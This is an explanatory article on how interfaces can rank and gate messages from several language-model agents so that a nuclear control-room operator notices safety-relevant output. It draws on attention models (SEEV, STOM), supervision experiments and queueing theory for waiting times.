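# Priority ordering and delivery controls for directing an operator's attention to safety-relevant AI agent output

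## What problem are ordering and gating meant to solve?

Priority ordering and delivery controls are interface features that determine which agent output a person sees first, and when, while supervising several AI agents at once. An agent here is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop with access to tools so that it can look up data and report on it without waiting for a question. The operator is the person who supervises the agents and remains responsible for the plant, the vehicles or the task. A message is one unit of agent output meant for the operator, such as a warning, a trend report, a recommendation or a question.

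Agents work in parallel and write quickly, while the operator reads one message at a time, usually in the middle of other work. Some messages will wait and some will go unread, so it matters which ones. The safety significance of a message is how much harm could follow if the operator does not act on it in the time available. The message with the most safety significance may not be the newest or most striking one on the screen.

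An interface can respond with priority ordering or a delivery mode. Priority ordering presents waiting messages by assigned importance instead of time of arrival. A delivery mode is the rule that sets when and how a message reaches the operator. If the interface neither ranks nor gates messages, operators choose what to read next themselves, which is called unaided attention allocation.

Research on AI agents in general describes the same difficulty. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the familiar model of computing, in which a human issues commands and a computer executes them, fails once agents run continuously and in large numbers. Supervision then means deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of agent activity as dense, lengthy and quick to accumulate, and finds that oversight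 often demands more than users can keep up with.

### A control room with a room full of agents

A nuclear power plant is a useful test case because its operators already face more alarms than they can read when something goes wrong, and missing an important one can have serious consequences. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes what a team of language-model agents might look like there. Michael Hildebrandt, of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway, wrote it for PSAM 18, a July 2026 conference on probabilistic safety assessment. In the paper, several agents and the human crew exchange messages in a shared "workroom" while the plant keeps running. Hildebrandt compares the workroom to Microsoft Teams or Discord for AI agents in the conference abstract.

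A typical workroom has seven agents. One monitors alarms, one retrieves procedures, one specialises in a piece of equipment or a plant system, one watches the crew's workload, and one searches records of past events at other plants. An adversarial reviewer challenges weak claims and stale readings. An operations coordinator asks the others for evidence and prepares short briefings for the humans. Hildebrandt also describes a listener that summarises the operators' conversation.

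Each agent's role has a limit. The alarm monitor tracks which alarms are active, which are unacknowledged and which came first in a cascade, but it should not infer a cause without explicit evidence. The procedure agent can quote the conditions for entering an emergency procedure, but should not assert that the plant meets them unless someone has checked current plant data. Hildebrandt's reason for having several agents is that each can keep a narrow watch in parallel, which a single agent with one crowded context could not do as well.

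The workroom only advises. It reads plant data through read-only queries, and licensed operators keep control of the plant through the usual channels. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Authority*, part of a companion work by Hildebrandt, says that operators should keep this control as a matter of principle, even where the AI is demonstrably more accurate than they are on routine tasks, because a rare undetected error could be severe. An agent cannot open a valve, but it can still do harm by giving bad advice or by producing so much text that the operator misses good advice from another agent. Ordering and gating address the second problem.

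### How free conversation among agents goes wrong

Hildebrandt mainly argues that agents left to talk freely will not organise themselves the way a competent human crew does. Much of this follows from how a language model runs. Software assembles a snapshot of the conversation and the available data, and the model generates a reply from that snapshot. The model receives no new information while it generates the reply unless the software interrupts or restarts it. A reply takes anything from seconds to minutes, and the plant may change before it appears.

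Response pile-up is the simplest failure. If a low-flow alarm reaches every agent in the room at once, they all start writing, and none can see the others' replies. The operator then gets a batch of overlapping answers. Some may contradict each other, and the slower ones may address a point the crew has already settled.

Two agents are enough to create an echo loop: one replies to the operator, the other comments on the reply, the first answers the comment, and the exchange continues without any operational need. Hildebrandt is less concerned about the wasted computing than about the burden on whoever has to monitor the traffic, which can "obscure the one message that matters".

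Agents can also produce too much output. People in a meeting judge from glances, posture and tone how much talk the others will tolerate. Text-based agents lack most of these cues and may answer every input at full length, since training rewards helpful replies. Hildebrandt writes that without limits on length and pace, the system can become "unsafe by being too cooperative".

Most of the remedies the paper proposes for these failures act before a message reaches the operator. Software can send a question to one specialist agent instead of all of them, cap the number of turns, and let an agent file a "pass", a short logged note that it has nothing to add. Hildebrandt also recommends a single agent for simple question-and-answer work, because every extra agent adds what the paper calls a coordination tax: more turns, more summaries, and more chances for agents to work from inconsistent information.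 Ordering and gating are for the messages that remain, and there may still be many of them during a serious plant disturbance.

In Nuclear AI Wiki's *Scenario 3*, a disturbance in a pressurised water reactor sets off alarms across the cooling circuit, the steam generators and the containment building, and within seconds there are more alarms than the operator can process. Five agents then respond at once, each with 200 to 400 tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. Together, that is roughly 750 to 1,500 words, or three to six minutes of steady reading, on top of the alarms. In a separate illustration, Nuclear AI Wiki's *Delivery Modes* assumes eight seconds of processing per agent, so five agents running in parallel would have all that text ready in about eight seconds. These are a designer's illustrative figures, but even if they were far off, the agents would still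 produce text faster than the operator could read it.

A plain chat log is a poor tool for catching up. An operator who returns to the workroom after ten minutes at the control panels finds a chronological transcript and has to work out from it what changed and what the agents disagree about. Hildebrandt calls this a weak form of supervision.

### The claim that delivery controls direct attention better

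The companion work, *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), condenses a series of six reports on language-model agents in nuclear operations. In its *Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits*, Hildebrandt writes that when several agents report at once and the system's design gives no help, people by default attend to what came last or what stands out, rather than what matters most for safety. An agent that reports a minor anomaly in vivid language may therefore win attention over one that reports a significant trend in neutral language. Hildebrandt argues that delivery controls, together with an agent that condenses the others' output for the operator, impose a priority order "that unaided attention allocation would not achieve".

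That condensing agent is the SA Bridge. SA stands for situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The definition goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Situation Awareness*, the SA Bridge's job is to maintain that understanding without adding any analysis of its own.

Suppose one agent writes that a ventilation fan has failed abruptly and calls the readings alarming. Another writes that the flow of water pumped into the reactor's cooling circuit has risen slowly for three hours, with no matching rise in the flow out. The slow trend could mean a leak, but the message about it is duller, and if it arrived first, newer text has already pushed it up the screen. A conventional alarm has a colour and a sound that somebody chose in advance to match its importance. A language model generates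 new wording for each message, so how dramatic a message sounds may have little to do with how serious it is.

The passage makes two claims that need separate evidence: that people follow recency and salience, and that interface controls produce a different order. The different order may also be no better, because an interface that ranks badly will consistently direct the operator to the wrong message. Recency is sometimes a sensible guide. Where agents answer from snapshots, the newest message often rests on the most recent plant data, and an experienced operator may have good reason to read it first.

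Hildebrandt offers all of this as design reasoning and reports no experiment. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 4* calls the control-room scenarios thought experiments, not proposals for deployment. *Report 6* lays out an eight-level path for building a test environment in which researchers could investigate the series' claims, but operators work with the agents in a simulator only at the last level. The PSAM abstract mentions a prototype in which Hildebrandt developed and evaluated the coordination mechanisms, but the full paper gives no results from it. The wiki's description of flow gating and priority ordering as "essential, not optional" therefore goes further than its evidence.

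### How many agents can one person supervise?

The wiki estimates that a single operator can track four to six agents in normal operation, when they write little. During a transient, a rapid change in the state of the plant, the agents write more and the operator also has manual tasks, so even three agents may be too many. Hildebrandt cites two constraints from psychology: different kinds of mental work draw on separate but limited resources, and working memory holds about four independent items. Neither yields the wiki's numbers directly. An agent that stays silent for an hour takes almost none of the operator's attention, while one that writes constantly could fill an afternoon. The number of agents is therefore at best a proxy for the rate of messages and the effort needed to judge each one, both of which the wiki lists among the factors that affect the limit.

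The estimate is based on a curve relating overall performance to the number of agents. Each added agent widens coverage of the plant, but eventually the work of coordinating agents and reading their output outweighs the gain, and performance falls. Three agents that the operator can follow may therefore protect the plant better than six that are too many to follow. The number at which performance peaks is unknown. Hildebrandt states that no published study has characterised the curve for systems of language-model agents, and treats measuring it as a prerequisite for deciding how many to deploy.

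The wiki's own designs are hard to reconcile with these figures. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Emergency Response* describes operator attention as the scarcest resource in an emergency, yet it typically deploys seven agents. The page with the capacity estimates also recommends fewer agents in normal operation and more during transients, although it estimates that the operator can follow fewer of them during transients. Adding agents as capacity falls makes sense only if a summariser and a controlled queue spare the operator from following each agent individually. If the ordering or the summary fails in an emergency, the operator has to deal with seven agents when even three might be too many.

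There is no operating experience to settle the matter, because the language models now widely used at American nuclear plants do a different job. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that became available to the US fleet in August 2026, as a tool for finding and using documents. An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) says that NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Regulators are also at an early stage. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* explains that the first round of RegLab, an exercise for regulators, plant operators and developers, used a hypothetical case to examine AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) suggests that language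 models might help filter alarms as an advisory add-on, but leaves open whether they would have to be right every time and whether operators would trust them when they should.

### What order, what timing, and who decides

Talk of "delivery controls" tends to run together three design choices that can vary independently.

An interface can control the order in which agents' messages appear and when they appear. It can order messages by time of arrival, severity, how long the operator has left to act, or which agent sent them. It can broadcast each message as soon as an agent produces it, or use a flow gate, which holds messages in a ranked queue until the operator releases them. An interface could also rank messages without holding any back, by keeping a live list with the most severe at the top, or hold them back and release them in order of arrival.

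A flow gate holds back information, unlike an approval gate, which blocks an agent's action until a human confirms it. The danger of a flow gate is that the operator learns something too late. Hildebrandt's two works also use the term "delivery modes" slightly differently. In the PSAM paper, delivery modes mostly govern which agents receive a message, while in the wiki they govern how output reaches the human, which is the sense relevant to the operator's attention.

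The remaining choice is who ranks the output. In the flood scenario, the designer fixes the order in advance. The agent that tracks procedures reports first, the one that diagnoses alarms second, and the one that combines everything third, while the specialists report on request. The operator controls only the pace. This order is based on role, so it may not match safety significance. If the steam-generator specialist has the most serious finding, the operator won't see it until they ask for it or the combined summary includes it.

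*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a set of agents for a simulated air traffic control centre, where a task queue ranks emerging conflicts between aircraft by severity and by the time left before they occur. A separate component sets how forcefully each conflict is presented, from informing the controller to proposing an action that needs a single confirmation. The controller remains legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart, but software determines which conflict tops the list. Misranking occurs when software, a designer's rule or a hurried human gives a message a higher or lower priority than its safety significance warrants. A flow gate can make this worse by keeping an underrated message out of sight.

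## How do operators allocate attention when nothing orders the output for them?

A ranking that is sometimes wrong may still be useful, depending on what operators would read without it. Hildebrandt thinks they turn to whatever came last or stands out most. No experiment seems to have tested this on messages from language-model agents. The closest evidence comes from people scanning cockpit instruments, managing several simulated tasks and watching robots, and it supports only part of the claim.

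### The SEEV model of where people look

SEEV is a model that predicts which part of a visual scene a person will look at. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues have worked on it since 2001, mostly with pilots in mind. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, a NASA simulation of human operators, using this formula:

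P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

AOI means "area of interest", such as one instrument or one agent's panel, and P(AOI) is the likelihood that the person looks there. The capital letters are properties of the display and the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each one influences the person's attention.

Salience (S) is how much an event stands out physically. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes and head, and it is the only term that makes a person less likely to look at an area. MIDAS calculates it as the angle between the new area and the one the person is looking at, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1.

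Expectancy (EX) reflects how often something changes in an area, since people look more often where there is usually something new to see. Value (V) is the importance of each current task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, summed over the tasks. If avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2, a front window with a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second has a value of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

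An operator who wanted to catch as much important information as possible would allocate attention by expectancy and value. In *Executive Control*, a chapter of their textbook *Applied Attention Theory* (2008), Wickens and McCarley call salience and effort "nuisance" properties. A flashing light may report something trivial, and placing a display at the far end of the desk doesn't make it less important. Salience helps if a designer has matched it to importance, as with a well-chosen alarm colour.

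### Scoring two messages

In the earlier example, a ventilation fan has failed and a slow trend could mean a leak. Suppose the fan message has just appeared in a bright banner close to where the operator is looking, and comes from an agent that writes often. The leak message is in plain text on a screen 45 degrees away, and comes from an agent that rarely writes. The scores below are invented for illustration. They use Gore and colleagues' scales, with salience divided by four so that no term exceeds 1, and all terms have equal weight.

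| Term | Fan failure (vivid, minor) | Possible leak (plain, serious) |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Effort (subtracted) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expectancy | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Value | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **1.65** | **1.08** |
| Expectancy and value only | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If looks divide in proportion to the totals, the fan gets about 60% of them. Without salience and effort, the possible leak would get 57%. If the interface swaps the positions of the two messages and changes nothing else, the possible leak scores 1.48 and the fan 1.25. The more serious message then scores higher even though it is still less salient. In SEEV's terms, priority ordering works largely by making the important message easier to reach. With a heavier weight on salience, the swap might not be enough to put the possible leak first.

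The example also shows where the model fits agent output badly. A pilot knows the altimeter matters before looking at it, but an operator has to read some of a new message to know its value, unless the interface marks its importance. Until then, the operator can only estimate that value from what the same agent has written before.

Expectancy is also a problem, even though it is one of the rational terms, because it draws attention to agents that produce output often. An agent that watches for rare, serious events will be silent most of the time, and an operator who has learned this will seldom check it.

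### How well SEEV predicts, and what pilots miss

Wickens and Sebok report that the SEEV model predicted how pilots spread their attention across a realistic simulated 747 cockpit with a correlation of 0.85. This result concerns where people look on average, which is easier to predict than whether they notice a particular event.

In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 studies of whether pilots in flight simulators noticed an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. An extended version of SEEV predicted miss rates that had a correlation of 0.73 with the observed ones. Pilots missed 48% of events that were the first in an otherwise trouble-free experiment, and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure.

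The gap came from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23% once pilots had met a first failure. For events on cockpit instruments, the miss rate was 41% both before and after a first failure. A control room is more like an instrument panel than a view through a windscreen, so the 41% is probably the more relevant figure. It comes from trained pilots in simulators, watching displays whose layout they knew.

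### Choosing whether to leave a task

Reading a message often commits the operator to more work, such as checking a reading or opening a procedure, so the operator must decide whether to leave the current job as well as where to look. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) addresses this decision with the strategic task overload management (STOM) model, designed for people who have more tasks than they can do at once and must take them in turn.

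In the model, the operator repeatedly chooses between staying with the ongoing task and switching to one that is waiting. A waiting task is more attractive if it is high-priority, interesting and easy, and has a salient reminder. Priority and interest also make the ongoing task harder to leave, but salience does not, because people don't need a reminder of what they are already doing. At each step, the model adds up these influences for every task, converts the totals into probabilities and uses them to pick an outcome.

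Wickens and colleagues combined 31 experiments to set the weights. Across 25 estimates, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). Across eleven experiments, they chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points. The evidence on the other attributes was too thin for numerical weights, with three studies on priority and one on interest. For salience, the researchers inferred from switching times that a sound has a 12% advantage over a visual interruption.

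Most of these experiments involved choices made within about a second, and many did not truly overload anyone. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an operator would behave ten minutes into a diagnosis. But the reluctance to switch does appear in accidents. Wickens and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where operators became so engaged in diagnosing the fault that they failed to perceive a critical indicator.

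The people in these experiments switched too little, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply drawn to the latest message. In a busy control room, operators may keep working on their current problem instead of turning to the newest message.

### Tests with a robot arm and a life-support system

*Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) is the main test of STOM. In its first experiment, people worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that runs four simplified flight tasks at once. Task difficulty affected switching between tasks, but priority did not. In the second experiment, people divided their time between a spacecraft's environmental controls and a simulated robot arm, and STOM accounted for over 95% of the variance in how they divided it.

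*Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control* (Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues) describes in detail what is evidently the second experiment. About 55 students took part (the paper gives both 54 and 56). They monitored gas levels in a cabin, repairing occasional faults such as leaks and stuck valves, and also moved an imaginary astronaut on the end of the robotic arm, either by hand or by supervising an autopilot. The two tasks were on separate screens, and a head tracker recorded which screen each student faced.

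A decision aid helped with the faults for six trials, then gave no advice on the seventh, without warning. The researchers compared eight conditions, which varied by whether the arm was controlled by hand or on autopilot, whether a fault had occurred yet, and whether the aid was available. Attention to the cabin system rose during faults and was higher when the arm was on autopilot. The autopilot group attended to the cabin system 73% of the time during an ordinary fault and 83% of the time when the aid gave no advice.

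Participants rated both tasks for interest, salience, difficulty and priority. An unweighted sum of the first three predicted the division of attention with a correlation of 0.979, or 96% of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds because the correlation describes eight averages, not the individual choices of 55 people. STOM originally treated difficulty as a reason to avoid a task, but the researchers reversed its sign after seeing that people spent longer on harder tasks. They also had to infer some ratings because not everyone had rated each phase separately.

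The difficult conditions also needed attention. A leaking cabin with no decision aid is harder to manage than a healthy one, and a sensible person would spend more time on it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether difficulty itself drew people's attention or whether they judged well what needed doing.

### Does it help to tell people what matters?

Priority is the attribute closest to safety significance, but Wickens and colleagues left it out of their final equation because it worsened the fit of some versions. The robot-arm experiment was a poor test of priority because the researchers had told every participant that the two tasks were equally important, so there was little difference to follow.

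Other experiments varied the instructions. Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, told some participants to prioritise a tracking task (using a joystick to keep a moving circle centred) and others to treat all four tasks equally. The first group rated tracking as more important, at 5.5 against 2.3 on the questionnaire, but switched between tasks no differently. Zabala also describes a 2017 experiment by Gutzwiller and Sitzman that kept difficulty constant and heavily stressed priority in the instructions. This emphasis affected neither the number of switches nor the time people spent on the task.

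Zabala planned for 80 participants but got only 27 because of the pandemic, and a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), however, found in *Workload overload modeling* that priority influenced switching on the same task battery, partly by determining whether people stayed longer on a harder task. Gutzwiller's doctoral dissertation, *Switch choice in applied multi-task management*, also reports that both difficulty and priority had an influence in its first experiment. The two accounts may draw on the same data, and the 2015 meta-analysis describes the 2014 effect as small.

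The laboratory studies suggest that stated priority has a weak influence on switching, and perhaps none. Wickens and colleagues propose that this is because people encounter interest, salience and difficulty throughout the task, whereas priority was mentioned only once, in the instructions. If that is right, an operator who learns in training that leak warnings come first may still not read them first during a disturbance. A priority label on the message itself would serve as a reminder, although none of these experiments tested one.

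The effect of difficulty also contradicted STOM, which predicts that people prefer easier tasks. Zabala's participants switched to the tracking task more often when it was hard, about 24 times in a ten-minute trial compared with 20 when it was easy, probably because the circle drifted off target faster and needed correcting more often. If so, they were responding to what the task required, which is closer to SEEV's expectancy than to a preference for easy tasks.

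### What trained operators do well

Most participants in the switching experiments were students with an hour or two of practice. Professionals seem to choose tasks better without help. Wickens and McCarley describe a 1994 experiment by Raby and Wickens in which pilots flew a simulated approach to an unfamiliar airport under three levels of time pressure. The researchers had sorted nineteen tasks beforehand into those the pilots must, should or could do. As the workload rose, the pilots dropped the optional tasks first and kept up the essential ones.

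The pilots' priorities came from years of training, which may be why they held up when instructions given minutes earlier did not. Still, when the workload increased, the pilots did not move important tasks to the best times. Raby and Wickens concluded that working out a schedule takes mental effort that the tasks also need. The better pilots started important tasks earlier, switched between tasks faster and adapted more readily when priorities changed.

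Earlier scheduling studies had reached compatible results with much more abstract tasks. Sheridan and Tulga began publishing theirs in 1978. In the 1980 version, which Wickens and McCarley describe, bars on a computer display represented jobs, and people attended to a job by activating its bar. Knowing in advance which jobs were coming and how long they would take helped people manage them well. Wickens and McCarley also cite a 1991 scheduling experiment by Moray and colleagues as consistent with the idea that scheduling takes effort.

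Agent messages arrive without that preview. An operator with a plain chat log does not know what is coming, how long each message will take to deal with, or how soon it will be too late to act. Freed's 2000 model of task management weighs the slack before a deadline, the consequences of missing it, the length of the task and the disruption of switching. A four-minute task due in five minutes has one minute of slack. An operator could apply this reasoning only if the messages, or the list that holds them, showed each task's length and deadline.

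SEEV's expectancy and value terms alone can serve as a standard for where people ought to look. Wickens and colleagues cite two studies, one of operating-theatre nurses, in which experts came closer to this standard than less skilled people did. But those experts had learned displays that stay in one place and mean the same thing every day. A nuclear operator knows the control panels that way but would have to learn each agent separately, and an agent's next message could be about almost anything in its field.

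Operators also use information that a ranking may lack. Wickens and McCarley review evidence that people tend to finish a subtask before turning to an interruption, and that they resume the original work more quickly when they do. In vehicle or process control, operators may also wait until the system is stable before looking away. Software that ranks messages by severity alone does not account for whether the operator is mid-subtask or the system is stable. The operator already has this context, though some of it could be added to a ranking, since one of Hildebrandt's proposed agents monitors the crew's workload.

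### What draws the eye to a robot

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), the most recent study of supervisors' gaze, introduces a tool that tracks where people look and then prompts them to explain why their gaze moved. Twelve people with no special training each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, with three camera views per robot. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

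For each kind of robot behaviour, the researchers divided its share of the gaze shifts from one robot to the other by its share of the viewing time. A score above 1 meant that the behaviour drew more looks than its frequency would explain. Purposeful actions and fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. Participants who watched the same setting agreed fairly well about which actions drew their gaze, scoring 0.54 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement across all twelve participants was only 0.24.

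When participants ranked what had moved their gaze, six put the robot's behaviour first, four put visual features first and two put the task first. Some shifts were deliberate checks on the other robot, while others followed something conspicuous on the screen. Participants gave these explanations afterwards, and one wondered whether the replay had produced a false memory. Zhou and colleagues state that the study cannot separate looks driven by the task from those driven by salience. Participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

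The low score for idle robots matters for safety because, in a real fleet, the stuck robot may be the one that needs help. One participant described getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again once it seemed to have found something. The participants had no duty to intervene, so a working supervisor might well behave differently. An operator could similarly overlook an agent that has stopped reporting, and a ranked list of messages would not help because the agent has sent nothing to rank.

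### Does the wording of a message matter?

Hildebrandt's claim about vivid language goes beyond both models. Gore and colleagues count the loudness of an utterance as salience but explicitly exclude its content. So in SEEV, a red banner makes an operator more likely to look, but the word "alarming" does not. Wording could still matter once the operator has started reading, by making the message more interesting and so harder to stop reading.

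There is indirect evidence that interesting content draws attention. Wickens and McCarley cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Horrey and Wickens, who found that real telephone conversations disrupted driving more than artificial tasks designed to demand similar mental work. They attribute the difference to interesting content. In Zabala's eye-tracking results, however, people who found a task more interesting did not look at it for significantly longer than others doing the same task, and this was true of all four tasks.

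No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the wording, stated confidence or position of AI-written messages and measured which ones a supervisor read first. Recent work on supervision tends to measure other things. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated vehicles and drones, and found that vibrations from a vest raised their self-rated awareness of hazards without adding to their workload. This finding is about the channel a warning uses, not how its text should be written. Researchers could easily test wording by giving operators the same findings in neutral and dramatic versions, shuffling the order, and tracking which ones they open.

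### How far "recency or salience" holds

Salience has good support as an influence on attention. Both models include it, and it can outweigh importance, at least in the laboratory. In three experiments that Wickens and colleagues summarise, people favoured a salient, easy task over one they considered more interesting and more important.

Neither SEEV nor STOM has a term for recency. New messages do have an advantage in a chat log, but under these models that advantage would come from the movement of fresh text on the screen and from the newest entry appearing where the operator is already looking. Both result from the layout, so a designer could remove much of the advantage without ranking anything, for example by giving each agent a fixed panel.

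Recency or salience is a reasonable first guess at what guides the attention of an untrained or overloaded person facing unfamiliar agents. Experienced operators, however, look where they have learned that important things happen, and they protect essential tasks under pressure. Operators also tend to stay with the current problem, which may be the greater danger during a plant disturbance. An operator absorbed in a diagnosis may not look at the message list at all, and ordering the list better would then make no difference.

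## How does a priority queue order agent output, and how much waiting does it save?

An operator working through a ranked list is like a single clerk serving a line of customers, a situation queueing theory describes. The operator is the "server" and each message is a "job". A job's service time is how long the operator spends reading and handling the message. Its waiting time is how long the message sits unread before that.

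Suppose one alarm prompts five agents to write at once, and each message takes the operator a minute. The messages wait zero, one, two, three and four minutes, for an average of two. In a random order, the most important message also waits two minutes on average. Ranking can cut its wait to zero, but the average over all five is still two minutes because the other four messages fill the remaining places in the queue.

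### Classes and waiting times

A priority queue divides messages into classes. The operator takes the next message from the highest class that has any waiting, usually the oldest in that class. In Hildebrandt's workroom, a designer might put new alarms in the top class, cautions from procedures in the middle, and reports of similar events at other plants at the bottom.

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the standard formula for the mean wait when the operator always finishes the current message before opening another:

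W_k = R / [(1 − ρ_1 − … − ρ_(k−1)) × (1 − ρ_1 − … − ρ_k)]

W_k is the mean wait in class k, where class 1 has the highest priority. The load ρ_k is the share of the operator's time that class k needs, which equals its arrival rate times its mean service time. R is the average time left on the message the operator is reading when a new one arrives, counting zero if the operator is free. It equals half the sum, over all classes, of the arrival rate times the mean of the squared service time. The formula assumes that messages arrive independently at random and that the total load is below 1.

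A new top-class message waits for the operator to finish the current message (R) and then to deal with any top-class messages already in line. The average number in line equals the arrival rate times the average wait, so dealing with them takes ρ_1 × W_1. Solving W_1 = R + ρ_1 × W_1 gives W_1 = R / (1 − ρ_1). A lower-class message must also wait for every higher-class message that arrives while it is in line, which adds the other factor to the formula.

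Suppose that safety-significant messages arrive at 0.1 a minute and routine ones at 0.7. Service times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, so many are short and a few are long. The mean of the squared service time is then 2, so R is ½ × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 minutes.

| Order | Significant messages | Routine messages |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.00 min | 4.00 min |
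| Significant messages first | 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 min | 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.2) = 4.44 min |

The average wait doesn't show the long waits, which matter most for safety. If significant messages are useful only when the operator opens them within five minutes, the operator would open 29% of them too late under first come, first served, and about 0.9% with priority.

Waiting also depends on how much service times vary. Suppose nine messages in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes. The mean is still one minute and the load is still 0.8, but the first-come wait rises from 4 to 6.5 minutes, and the wait for significant messages under priority rises from 0.89 to 1.44 minutes. If every message took exactly one minute, those waits would be 2 and 0.44 minutes. Limiting message length can therefore shorten waits even if the average reading time stays the same.

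### Ordering redistributes the waiting

In the example, each significant message waits 3.11 minutes less under priority and each routine message waits 0.44 minutes more. There are seven routine messages for every significant one, and 7 × 0.44 is about 3.11, so the gains and losses cancel out. Virtamo gives the general result, Kleinrock's conservation law, under which the sum of each class's mean wait times its load is the same for any order of service. Here the sum is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 with or without priority.

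Even reading the newest message first leaves the average wait unchanged. *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture (Odoni, 2006), lists first come first served, random order and last come first served as having equal mean waits. However, individual waits vary much more when the operator reads the newest message first. In the example, the standard deviation is 13.6 minutes, compared with 4.9 minutes when they read the oldest first. An operator who reads the newest first handles most messages quickly but leaves a few waiting for a long time, and any of those could be serious.

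Radiology offers an example of this redistribution, because software already sorts scans for a human reader. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 triage devices, most of which look for a single condition and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated one radiologist using several such devices. Giving all flagged scans the same priority shortened waits for both conditions the devices looked for. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency saved more time for the most urgent condition and slightly less for the other. Patients with a third condition, which was ranked second in urgency but had no device looking for it, waited much longer than before.

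These results come from a simulation. The researchers had no clinical data on several devices working together, so they checked the simulation against queueing theory. The arithmetic also applies to agent messages, but the waiting times in minutes do not, because a scan in their model takes half an hour to read. A queue of agent messages would similarly delay any serious finding that its ranking rules miss.

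Reducing the total waiting requires fewer messages, shorter ones or more people. In the example, halving the routine messages without any ranking gives every message a mean wait of 0.82 minutes, slightly less than the wait for significant messages alone under priority ordering. Adding a second operator who can take any message cuts the mean wait from 4 minutes to 0.19, according to the formula that *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies to people who review escalated agent decisions. Hildebrandt's proposals to let agents pass and to limit their turns may therefore help the operator more than a good ranking would, provided they remove only messages nobody needs.

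### Should an urgent message interrupt the current one?

Under the rule used so far, called non-preemptive, a significant message waits until the operator finishes the current one. Under a preemptive rule, the operator switches to it immediately and returns to the interrupted message later. In the example, this would cut the mean wait for a significant message from 0.89 minutes to 0.11 minutes, or about seven seconds. Waiting and interruptions would delay routine messages by an average of 4.56 minutes, up from 4.44.

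Interruption saves at most the time left on the message already open, so it matters less when the queue is long. In the example, interruption raises the saving for significant messages from 3.11 to 3.89 minutes, which is a ratio of 1.25. Mastrianni and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.25 in their radiology model at the same load of 0.8, and the ratio fell towards 1 as the load rose.

The preemptive figures assume that operators resume exactly where they stopped. In practice, they have to find their place again and may have to reread, especially if they stopped partway through a subtask. If they had to restart each interrupted message, routine messages would wait longer than the formula predicts. The interrupted "message" may also be a procedure step or valve check that could be unsafe to abandon halfway.

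Data networks can get most of the benefit without interrupting anything. As Virtamo describes, they send long packets in small pieces and let urgent traffic go between the pieces. Agents could similarly send a two-line finding and hold the supporting detail until the operator asks for it. The operator would then soon reach a natural break and could check whether something more urgent has arrived.

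### What happens near capacity

Waiting time grows slowly at first as agents write more, then very quickly. In the table, significant messages stay at 0.1 a minute and only routine messages increase. All waits are in minutes.

| Routine messages per minute | Total load | First come, first served (all) | Priority: significant | Priority: routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
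| 0.7 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 19.0 | 1.06 | 21.1 |
| 0.9 or more | 1 or more | no limit | 1.11 | no limit |

Odoni gives a similar example, a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. The mean wait is 69 seconds when 30 aircraft arrive per hour and 625 seconds when 45 do. A 1% increase in traffic lengthens the wait by about 3% at the lower rate and 19% at the higher one.

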